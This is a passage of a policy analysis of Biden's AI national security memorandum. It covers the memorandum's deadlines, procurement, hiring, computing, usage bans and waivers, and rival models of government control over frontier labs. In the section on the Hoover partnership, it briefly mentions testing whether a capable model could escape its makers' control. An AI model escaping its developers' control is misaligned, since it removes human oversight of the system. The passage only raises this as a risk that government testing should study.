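Sections 3.1 and 4 of the memorandum contain ten orders with deadlines, and only one of the deadlines fell before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. The day after the memorandum's release, McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that much of the work would be left to the next administration's discretion. The dates below include some from section 6, on coordination.

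| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a working group on buying AI |
| 8 December 2024 | Chief AI officers of eleven agencies form a coordination group |
| 22 January 2025 | The coordination group sets up a committee on AI talent |
| 21 February 2025 | Departments identify AI training for their staff |
| 22 April 2025 | Departments issue their own rules for using AI in national security |
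| 22 May 2025 | The working group recommends changes to purchasing rules |
| 21 July 2025 | Agencies report to the president on everything they have done |
| 24 October 2025 | The coordination group reports on how well agencies are sharing AI systems |

The coordination group was meant to stop agencies from buying systems that duplicated each other or could not work together. Its chairs were the chief AI officers of the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office. A chief AI officer is the senior official responsible for an agency's use of AI. The Pentagon had had a chief digital and AI officer since 2022, so this order required little change there.

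Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in the early space age the government had built "entire agencies essentially out of whole cloth" to run spy satellites and study Soviet ones. He wanted a change of that size for AI, though not necessarily a new agency. The bodies Biden created were small by comparison: a working group, a coordination group and a committee, all made up of people with other jobs.

The public cannot check whether agencies met most of the deadlines, because the agencies were to send their reports to the president. The officials behind the memorandum also left office soon after it was issued. Buchanan said "we were all out by January."

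On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's executive order on AI, including the memorandum. He left the memorandum in place, though he had little reason to enforce its orders to agencies. Sullivan correctly told The Cognitive Revolution that August that the new administration "has not discarded" it. Late in the year Buchanan said he did not know its status. It stayed in force until June 2026, when the White House issued NSPM-11, which ended both the memorandum and its "associated guidance."

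### Buying from companies new to government

Federal agencies normally buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a very long rulebook meant to keep purchases fair and honest. An agency describes what it needs, companies compete, and officials document their choice. Established defense contractors have whole departments to handle this process, but a frontier lab may not. A lab may also replace its best model before an agency has finished choosing.

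Biden gave the working group 210 days to propose changes to the regulation, meant to speed up purchases and let companies "without experienced contracting teams" compete. Agencies were to give more weight to technical quality and to favor systems that work with other companies' products, which makes it easier to change suppliers. Biden also told agencies to speed up accreditation, the security approval software needs before it can run on a classified network. But the council in charge of the regulation only had to "consider" adopting the group's proposals. In April 2025, five weeks before the proposals were due, Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation for unrelated reasons.

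In June 2025, without waiting for either reform, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts with the same limit. The contracts were for prototypes of AI tools for military work. Together they were worth up to $800 million, but the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million.

OpenAI's contract was an "other transaction agreement," which falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress had let the Pentagon use such agreements for prototypes since the 1990s. The contract shows that the Pentagon could deal quickly with a frontier lab without the reforms in Biden's memorandum.

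Frontier models had also begun to reach classified networks before the memorandum. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret system for intelligence agencies. Two weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir and Amazon's secure cloud. The companies must have been working on the arrangement for some time.

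Ordinary employees waited longer for access to AI. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work with the government, told the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025 that AI was not yet available "at every workstation" in the Defense Department. That December the Pentagon opened the website GenAI.mil, where its roughly three million staff could use Google's Gemini for unclassified work. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11. Such announcements do not show how many people use the models or what for.

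In the same document, the White House blamed Biden's memorandum for agencies' dependence on single vendors, but Biden had used it to tell agencies to promote competition and make sure they had access to "a wide range of AI systems." The dependence was real. By early 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model in regular use on the military's classified systems, which gave Anthropic unusual leverage when it fell out with the Pentagon that winter. The dependence arose because Anthropic had reached those systems first and the Pentagon had been slow to bring in other companies. Trump's remedy was much like Biden's. He gave the security agencies until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several companies.

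### Hiring experts and losing them

Agencies needed staff who understood the AI they were buying, but such people were hard to recruit. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $191,900 a year in 2024, far less than a frontier lab paid an experienced researcher, and applicants for secret work could wait months for a clearance. Biden told five departments and the intelligence agencies to identify these obstacles when they next reviewed their hiring policies, and to use "all available authorities," including faster clearances, to overcome the shortage. He suggested scholarships for students who agreed to work for the government afterward. He also wanted programs that would give officials an inside view of the AI industry.

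The government had been hiring for a year by then. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that it took on "probably more than a thousand people" across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build up its AI capacity. The White House's published count was much lower, at a little over 200 in July 2024. The two figures may cover different groups. The White House counted people hired in an official "talent surge" that began in October 2023, while Buchanan was recalling two full years and may have included AI policy staff who were not technical experts. The White House figure is safer for specialists because Buchanan was estimating from memory. By either count, most of these people were hired before the memorandum, so their hiring was not a result of it.

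It is even less clear how many of them left, because nobody has published a total. New federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when they are easier to dismiss. The Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees in February 2025, when anyone hired in the last year of the talent surge was probably still on probation. The following month it abolished 18F, a team of software specialists who had helped agencies build and buy technology. Courts later ordered agencies to reinstate some of the dismissed employees, which makes the losses harder to count.

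The intelligence agencies lost people who would be harder to replace. Buchanan said that some of the people he had thought "the sharpest at understanding this technology" were gone. One was Vinh Nguyen of the NSA, whom he called one of the best civil servants he had worked with. Buchanan blamed Nguyen's dismissal on Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump.

Mulligan told the Aspen Security Forum that labs had spent much time explaining AI to senior officials, and that the 2024 election was followed by six months or more of "churn" and then "a whole new cast of characters." The departing officials took their knowledge with them. Every change of administration has this effect, but it does more harm when the technology changes every few months and the knowledge is mostly in people's heads.

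Trump also wanted more experts, so in NSPM-11 the White House told agencies to use special pay and hiring powers, create a training curriculum and start an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who could help when needed. A reserve could attract people who would not take a federal salary. However, many of the best qualified work for frontier labs or own shares in them, so an agency might ask a lab's employee whether to trust that lab's model.

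### Public computers for private models

The memorandum's orders on computing were looser than those on purchasing. Biden told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to "consider" large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated a computing center. Where appropriate, they were to make new centers capable of using frontier models for science and intelligence analysis. The Energy Department had 180 days to start testing federated AI, which links computers and data at several sites without moving everything to one place. The National Science Foundation was to keep sharing computing power with universities and nonprofits that could not afford their own.

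Sullivan explained part of the reasoning in his speech. General-purpose models can do far more than the specialized tools agencies used to order, but they cost much more to train and run, so it makes sense for agencies to share them. He admitted that funding was lacking. Federal spending on non-defense research had fallen that year, he said, and Congress had still not funded the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

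Electricity was another obstacle. Sullivan said the country might need "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power within a few years. CSIS put the country's total generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts. It also noted that Biden had told his chief of staff to "coordinate" faster building permits, an acknowledgment that many of the decisions belonged to Congress, states and cities. In July 2025 Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that China had added around 400 gigawatts in the previous year and the United States about 56.

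In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, for use by scientists there and at the country's two other nuclear weapons laboratories. The model's weights would sit on a government machine, so OpenAI could not see the scientists' secret questions or switch the model off remotely, as it could if they used a chatbot over the internet.

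But Venado is too small to make such a model in a reasonable time. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each about as fast for this purpose as an H100, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training a model just large enough to meet the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order would take it

10²⁶ ÷ (2,560 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.9 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 15 months at full theoretical speed, and probably three years in practice. By the end of 2024 xAI had a cluster with about 40 times as many comparable chips. Los Alamos could therefore run a frontier model and study it closely, but it would need OpenAI, or some other lab, for the next one.

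The gap may narrow. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 newer chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In June 2026 Trump asked for a plan, due by 3 September, to give all security agencies enough computing power, including high-security facilities for future AI systems. The White House made the facilities subject to "the availability of appropriations," so this plan too would need funding from Congress.

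### What agencies could not do with AI

Biden's officials wanted agencies to use more AI, but the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published with the memorandum, limited what they could use it for. The framework applied to all kinds of AI in national security systems, the government's computer systems for intelligence, military command and similar work. It left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive.

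Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- work out someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without thorough testing and trained human oversight
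- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Some of these bans added little. One barred agencies from using AI to "unlawfully" suppress speech, which the law already forbade. The word "solely" narrowed others, since an agency could still track a protester if it had a second reason. The bans on automated immigration decisions and on taking humans out of nuclear decisions went further, because they ruled out specific uses regardless of motive.

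Agencies could do most of the sensitive work if they took precautions. This "high-impact" category included identifying people in real time from biometrics for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. From 22 April 2025, an agency had to weigh in writing the benefits of such a system against its risks, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep checking it in use. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.

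One precaution required agencies to judge the quality of the data behind a system, which was difficult with privately built AI because frontier labs normally keep their training data secret. The White House therefore let agencies rely on "sufficient descriptive information" from the supplier. As a result, an official responsible for a system that might label someone a terrorist could be relying on the manufacturer's own description.

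An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a precaution for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, if following the precaution would increase certain risks, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to explain the decision in writing, tell the head of the department and the National Security Adviser within three days, and review every waiver annually. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments were to publish how many waivers they had granted. No provision allowed officers to waive the outright bans. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that officials meant to regulate sensitive uses rather than ban them.

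Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected on the day of the framework's release that security agencies should not be left to police themselves. The waiver rules support his objection. The official who could waive a safeguard was also responsible for removing "barriers" to AI and promoting its benefits inside the agency. Civil liberties officers had to list the waivers in their reports but could not block them, and nobody outside the executive branch had to approve them.

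A reporter raised a different objection in the briefing on the eve of the memorandum's release, according to the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024). He cited a new paper from the AI Now Institute, whose researchers warned that commercial models often make things up and may have learned from Americans' personal data. The officials replied that agencies had to approve any system before using it, that they would begin with trials to see which models suited which missions, and that the framework would keep being updated. These answers addressed the errors better than the personal data, which a lab may have put into a model before any agency sees it.

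The officials' main defense was that clear rules would make agencies faster. One said agencies were likely to experiment less without a policy on what they could and could not do. CSIS thought this plausible, because officials who fear breaking an obscure rule often find it safest to do nothing. Sullivan's example was the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. A train with reliable brakes can safely go faster, and the comparison partly fits the framework because realistic testing can reveal whether a model works. But much of the framework was about assessments, boards and inventories, which take time and do not make a model more reliable.

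Trump took the opposite view and complained of "undue bureaucracy." The evidence does not show who was right. The Pentagon signed its four large contracts and opened GenAI.mil while the framework was formally in force, so the rules cannot have been a very serious obstacle. But agencies under Trump may have paid little attention to the rules, in which case they neither helped nor hindered.

The framework presumably ended with the June 2026 memorandum. Trump retained general promises that agencies would not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and he asked for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused him of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy laws. Biden's rules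 had loopholes, but they named particular uses, so a critic or an inspector could point to the one an agency had broken, which is harder to do with a promise to obey the Constitution.

### Expertise or dependence

Buying access to frontier models has probably taught the government something about using AI. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI tools were basically unavailable on government computers, even unclassified ones, for his whole time in the White House. Mulligan compared reading about AI to reading about exercise, and she expected soldiers and intelligence officers, not industry, to come up with the best military uses. She was selling the product, but she was surely right that people learn a tool by using it.

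Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that adoption spread fastest when a senior commander started using a model and told everyone else to do the same. He thought the larger gains would come later, once people had redesigned missions around what AI can do. A commander can order staff to start using a chatbot tomorrow, but redesigning a mission takes people who know both the work and the model's limits, and who stay in their jobs long enough to finish.

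Buchanan's model for this was Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the development of nuclear-powered submarines after the Second World War. "Who's the Rickover of this era?" Buchanan asked. Rickover relied on private companies too, and Westinghouse built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. But he also recruited and trained his own engineers, who understood reactors well enough to challenge the company's designs, so the Navy did not have to take its suppliers' word.

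The government has bought much more frontier AI than it has trained. Outside nuclear and some cyber work, agencies got a product through the contracts but lost people who could evaluate it in the departures. Low prices may have made this worse. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google soon undercut them. An agency that has rebuilt its work around a model at that price will have little bargaining power when the price goes up.

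Using several suppliers, as both presidents wanted, protects an agency if one company fails or withdraws. It helps less with problems that all the labs share, such as models that make things up, and it gives staff more models to test. Holding the weights, as at Los Alamos, protects the government from being cut off, but the model goes out of date. In NSPM-11, the White House also let agencies adapt open-source AI or develop their own where commercial products were unsuitable. That would reduce their dependence the most, but it would require the experts they have found hardest to hire and keep.

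## How much control the government should have

In May 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz met White House officials in Washington to discuss AI. Andreessen later said the officials told them the government would leave AI to two or three large companies, control those companies directly, and allow no start-ups. The officials who have answered him describe a very different policy. If Andreessen was right, the administration had a drastic answer to the question Sullivan left open in January 2025, which was how much control a government should have over a powerful technology that private companies own.

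### What Andreessen said he heard

Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in AI start-ups. Horowitz told a milder version of the story first, in July 2024. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes his complaint that Biden's inner circle thought it knew that start-ups wouldn't be important and "that only a few companies will be able to field big models." An investor in start-ups would naturally dislike that forecast, but it isn't a plan to shut anyone out.

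On 26 November 2024, three weeks after Trump won the election, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials intended "full government control" of a small number of companies, according to Inside Analysis. He said the officials had told him not to bother with start-ups, which they would not allow to succeed. When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump," in a clip included in Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024).

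Andreessen told Bari Weiss of The Free Press much the same in December and called the meetings a key reason he endorsed Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He added that the officials were describing their agenda for a second Biden term. By then he had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, so he was also defending a political choice.

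Buchanan responded to Andreessen in March 2025 in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, his interview with Ezra Klein. He said he had met Andreessen once and that they had talked about start-ups and competition. When Klein asked whether Andreessen's account fit that conversation, Buchanan pointed to the administration's record on competition without saying yes or no. Sullivan had already told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen was about the advantages of American AI.

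Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard of such a plan, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. But Altman was describing different meetings, and OpenAI would presumably have been one of the few companies the plan favored.

### What the administration put in writing

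Biden's published policy favored competition. In January 2024 his officials described competition as central to their AI policy in the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden's 2023 executive order had told agencies to promote it and had set up a trial program to give researchers and smaller companies computing power and data. His budget office told agencies to buy AI from a variety of suppliers.

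In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's memory of officials telling him that the days of releasing code on the internet were over. In NSM-25, Biden also told the security agencies to promote competition, and he included no licensing system for AI companies and no plan for the government to own or command them.

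These documents cannot disprove a private remark about a second term that never happened. Buchanan also conceded to Klein that the economics of training favor big companies, though he said the administration was trying to counter that. Klein suggested that Andreessen might be arguing against an idea he had heard from people worried about AI safety, that the government would eventually have to regulate the most powerful models and stop their weights from circulating freely.

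Most likely, an official predicted a future with a few closely regulated labs, perhaps too confidently, and Andreessen took the prediction as a decision. That would also fit Horowitz's account. Andreessen's word is the only evidence of an actual plan to ban start-ups.

### Leaving it to the companies

Andreessen and Horowitz wanted the government to let companies build AI, set few rules, and buy what it needed. The Trump administration began close to this position. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained that governments were "too risk-averse." By 2026, however, companies faced reviews that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* likened to Biden's.

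Buchanan and Collins want to move beyond this approach, but they make the best case for it. They point out that nuclear weapons and space flight had no quick commercial use, so the government had to pay for them. AI had paying customers almost at once, and it ran on cloud computing systems that private companies already knew how to build.

The amounts support them. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American national output. Segal's figure for private investment in American AI in 2024, when output was about $29 trillion, comes to the same share:

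$109 billion ÷ $29,000 billion ≈ 0.4 percent

Investors put the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending into AI without needing a vote in Congress. They also spread the money among companies with different ideas, so one bad decision did not commit the whole country to the same mistake.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) explain how government testers could influence an AI company even without the power to block its model. When people sue over a dangerous product, courts usually weigh its risks against its usefulness and ask whether the maker took reasonable precautions. If testers had already shown that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its benefits, lawsuits could bankrupt even the biggest company. A company that followed the testers' guidance could earn a "safe harbor," or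 some protection from liability.

This works only if the testers publish what they find, and the Commerce Department's testing office had stopped publishing its safety reports by October 2026. Lawsuits are also poor protection against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. The company would therefore have too little reason to be careful.

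### Buchanan and Collins's bargain

In late 2025, Buchanan and Collins proposed a "grand bargain" that would leave AI in private hands but have the government do much more to help. In return, companies would help the government understand and use the technology.

The first priority is electricity. Anthropic estimated that the country would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net power from 2005 to 2020, then more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office. Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for the new plants while officials shorten the waits for grid connections, environmental reviews and power line permits. Otherwise, labs might train their models in the Persian Gulf, where an unhappy host government could cut them off. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he would sell chips to Gulf countries that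 met security standards, but would keep frontier training and most of the computing in the United States.

The government would also admit more foreign researchers and help labs guard against spies. Companies would lend agencies technical experts, explain their research to officials and cooperate more closely on testing. Buchanan and Collins stress this exchange of knowledge because they think the government must understand an industry to help it, and does not yet understand AI.

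The plan is attractive mainly because it requires little that either side would refuse. Its main weakness is that nobody could enforce it, since a new power line or a better visa system helps the whole industry, including a lab that refuses to work with the Pentagon. Officials could attach conditions to particular permits or contracts, but that would be closer to regulation than to a bargain. Buchanan and Collins expect "constant renegotiation," and they accept that if a single user could someday cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider sweeping rules even if they slowed innovation.

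Their model is the American railroad of the 1800s. Companies did most of the planning and building, they write, and the government supplied permits and sensible safety rules, including a standard track gauge, air brakes and couplings between cars. Congress did require air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893, after decades in which workers had lost hands or died joining cars. But the southern railroads agreed among themselves to adopt a gauge compatible with the northern one, and they moved the rails on thousands of miles of track over two days in 1886.

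The railroad companies standardized the track gauge because incompatible track was costing them business, whereas much of the harm from bad couplers fell on their workers. A bargain with AI companies would probably go the same way. They will gladly cooperate on electricity, which they need, but the government may have to make them take precautions that mainly protect other people.

### The Hoover partnership

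Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny designed the partnership around threats rather than products. Zelikow directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and Cuéllar was a judge on California's Supreme Court. Schmidt used to run Google and was an early investor in Anthropic. Matheny worked in Biden's White House and then led RAND.

They argue that testing American companies' products is not enough, because an enemy might build something that no American lab would, using data that no lab has. They say the government therefore needs its own ability to find out what the most malicious users could do with the most advanced AI, and whether a very capable model could escape its makers' control.

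A lead institution would do the most sensitive part of this work. Its staff would work inside and outside the labs and would have to protect the companies' trade secrets. They could combine a lab's model with classified data or train it further on that data, then use what they learned to develop defenses. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists must handle and sometimes create dangerous pathogens in specially protected laboratories.

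The partnership would include allied governments because much of the talent and equipment for AI is abroad. A small group of close allies would share the defense work, and a larger group of countries that supply the industry would have other responsibilities.

Testers would report the risks and benefits, but elected governments would decide how to balance them. Governments would also prepare a "playbook" of options for when AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement, which Zelikow and colleagues thought could happen in 2025. Officials would need continuous access to the best models to know when to take "extraordinary measures to secure them."

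The agenda for negotiating with companies includes money, land, electricity, hardware and training data. It also includes possible limits on a company's ability to control several stages of production (vertical integration) or buy competitors (horizontal integration). These limits could address part of Andreessen's complaint, because a lab that received public help might have to leave room for smaller firms.

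This proposal best addresses the officials' original worry, since it would give the government knowledge that did not come from the companies' own reports. But it would cost far more than the government has been willing to spend on the small testing office that Zelikow and colleagues saw as a starting point.

### A state-led project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running the main American AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected that once officials grasped how powerful AI was becoming, the labs would more or less agree to join a national effort, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, rather than be seized by soldiers. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

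In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), listing it first among its recommendations. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The Defense Secretary would give the project the government's highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others.

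The proposed Manhattan Project for AI was a plan for contracts and priority, and the companies would have kept their owners. The recommendation did not include nationalization, which means government ownership or direct command. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an AI program that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to apply AI to scientific research.

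The best argument for a state-led project is that it could pause for safety tests in the last stages of development. If several labs are close to a model that could decide a war, each has a reason to skip those tests to get there first. A single project would also give the government the advantages that Biden's officials lacked, namely knowledge, secrecy, early use and influence over the technology's direction. But the government would be tempted to hurry too if it thought China was close behind.

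### Power, speed and China

A state-led project would concentrate power the most, because the same government would control the army, the police and the most capable AI. The program would also be too secret for most members of Congress to examine. Aschenbrenner thought the Constitution and the ordinary chain of command would provide enough protection. But those checks depend on judges, legislators and officials who know what is happening and can refuse to take part. AI might reduce the number of people whose cooperation a president needs.

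Private control concentrates power in companies instead of the government. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who argues that large technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital life, and adds that they could cut weaker countries off from models or computing in a dispute. American companies are still subject to American courts, however, and customers who dislike one lab can switch to another. Both protections weaken if only two or three labs remain, as Horowitz said the White House was predicting.

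The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb in about three years, so governments can move fast, but it was building one product for one customer. Frontier labs improve their models partly by selling them to millions of people and learning what goes wrong, and partly by copying one another. A secret national project would end most of that and shut out many foreign researchers. Buchanan and Collins argue that companies working alone will also slow down, because they cannot build power lines or issue visas themselves. AI development is probably faster with some government help and slower under full government command.

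A government program could also provoke an arms race with China. Klein raised a similar objection with Buchanan about export controls, calling it "pretty damn antagonistic" to deny a rival the chips for the central technology of the next era. Buchanan, who had studied how countries mistake each other's defensive moves for threats, said the two countries probably did misunderstand each other to some degree. But he defended the controls and noted that he had flown to Geneva to talk with Chinese officials about AI safety.

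Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, pressed Sullivan on the same point by citing the American oil embargo that came before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that people who call the chip controls dangerously provocative often also call them useless, and that he had seen no sign of China deciding to go to war over them. He favored "managed competition," in which the two countries compete hard, keep talking, and do not expect either side to win for good.

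That answer works better for chip controls than for a national AGI project. Controls deny a rival chips, whereas by declaring a race to AGI, the United States would announce that it means to get ahead and stay there. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a Manhattan Project for AI would push China to respond, possibly with sabotage. Schmidt, who had helped write the Hoover proposal three months earlier, thus wanted a closer partnership but opposed a state-led race.

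The commission's case for racing was weak because, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out, it offered little evidence that China's government was trying to build AGI. Private labs can also alarm China, since their leaders talk openly about building superintelligence first. But a foreign government can dismiss a company's boast more easily than a program that Congress has funded.

### Industry influence and the revolving door

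All these arrangements depend on officials who can say no to the companies. Buchanan denied that Biden's order requiring reports on large training runs was a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the agency meant to control it to its own advantage. He told Klein that the labs "never knew that was coming" and that not all of them were pleased. He said they had mostly urged him to prepare for powerful AI, and the closest they came to a specific request was asking for more energy.

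Some start-ups suspected that OpenAI and other large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller rivals. Altman replied that he wanted rules only for "new and untested" work at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. His reply does not fully address the suspicion, because OpenAI could afford the lawyers that such rules would require.

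The clearest example of industry influence is Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent much of the previous year persuading Trump, and the government was to take 25 percent of the sales. The Verge asked Jake Sullivan about the decision in a January 2026 interview, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Sullivan had led a 2022 exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI race with China might go. He admitted that the exercise had not included a future president rolling back the chip controls, and said this was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part."

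The 25 percent share gives the government a financial reason to approve each sale, even when its security officials object. Closer ties between the state and the industry can therefore weaken public control, especially if the state becomes a business partner.

Biden's officials have faced criticism for their ties to the AI industry. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior members of the administration who had gone on to work in the industry by August 2026. The group, which investigates corporate influence on government, defined the industry broadly to include chipmakers, lobbyists, consultants and investment firms as well as labs. It acknowledged that the Trump administration had pushed some career officials out, but thought they could have found jobs elsewhere. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains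 from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that such hiring helps companies win weak rules and lucrative contracts.

Three of the people who mattered most to this policy have connections to Anthropic. Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly went to work there, and Buchanan became an outside adviser, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Kelly's case is the most awkward because she had run the AI Safety Institute, which signed a testing agreement with Anthropic and tested its model, and she joined the company a month after leaving. No evidence has emerged that the prospect of a job affected the tests, and their published results were unflattering to Anthropic. Still, an agency can avoid doubts about its impartiality by making its officials wait before they join a company they have tested.

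In his essay with Collins, Buchanan disclosed that he advises Anthropic, straight after citing the company's own estimate that the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power. The one thing he remembered labs asking him for while he was in office later became the first item in the bargain he proposed. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also think AI needs more electricity, so the proposal may still be right, but there is good reason to want an independent estimate of how much power is needed.

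Republicans have used these connections against Anthropic. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that the company's hiring of former Biden staff irritated Trump's AI officials in 2025, and that by June it was close to hiring a Republican as its top lobbyist. On 1 March 2026 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, revived Andreessen's story and said that the officials behind the supposed plan now worked for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). But in the clip that Klein played to Buchanan, Andreessen did not name the officials he had met. Sacks also came from an industry with a stake in the policy, venture capital.

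An older allegation about Buchanan's salary is weaker. Georgetown University kept paying him while he was in government, and the government reimbursed it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Federal agencies have borrowed university staff on such terms since the 1970s. The research center where Buchanan had worked got most of its money from a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife. Because the government covered the salary, the foundation was not paying Buchanan to make policy.

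These former officials' main views did not change when their employers did. Buchanan and Chhabra supported chip controls and faster military adoption of AI before either had a tie to Anthropic. However, those policies also suited frontier labs, which benefit when Chinese rivals lack chips and American agencies buy more AI. The labs may have hired people who already agreed with them. That is less sinister than paying people to change their views, but it still leaves the government with fewer experts independent of the industry.

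### What Sullivan has said since

Axios reported in January 2025 that Sullivan hoped to work from the private sector on the relationship between government and AI companies. He did not define the new model for that relationship, and with three days left in office he could not have carried out a proposal.

His interview with The Cognitive Revolution that summer suggests a deeper reason. He thought transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years, but he wasn't certain it would arrive even by 2030, so detailed rules written in 2025 might not suit the technology that eventually emerged. He wanted Congress or the executive branch to prepare a set of tools and then decide, in discussion with Silicon Valley and the rest of the country, when to use them. He also expected Congress to react only after AI had done visible harm, just as it had passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September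 2001.

He developed the point with Tal Feldman in a January 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, reposted as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe three disagreements: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each make eight possible futures. A state-led project is easiest to defend if superintelligence is coming, the leader keeps its lead and China is racing. If rivals can copy each advance within months, the same project would spend a great deal of money to keep a small lead.

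That month Sullivan told The Verge that American AI companies were "a national asset" and that the government should still set rules to protect safety and national security. He thought it dangerous for an industry to "wear the jersey" of one party, and he counted the separation of business from government among the country's great strengths. These views are much closer to the guardrails he had mentioned to Axios than to "something more ambitious." Yet a few months later, in *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan 2026), he called technology the central front in the rivalry with China, and governments do not usually stay separate from companies that are so important to a rivalry.

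His preference for flexible tools is sensible as long as someone creates them before they are needed, as Congress did with the law that let President Wilson take over the railroads in 1917. Without such a law, a president facing an AI emergency would have to rely on whatever older powers lawyers could find, and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act had already shown how much people would argue about using those powers.

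## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

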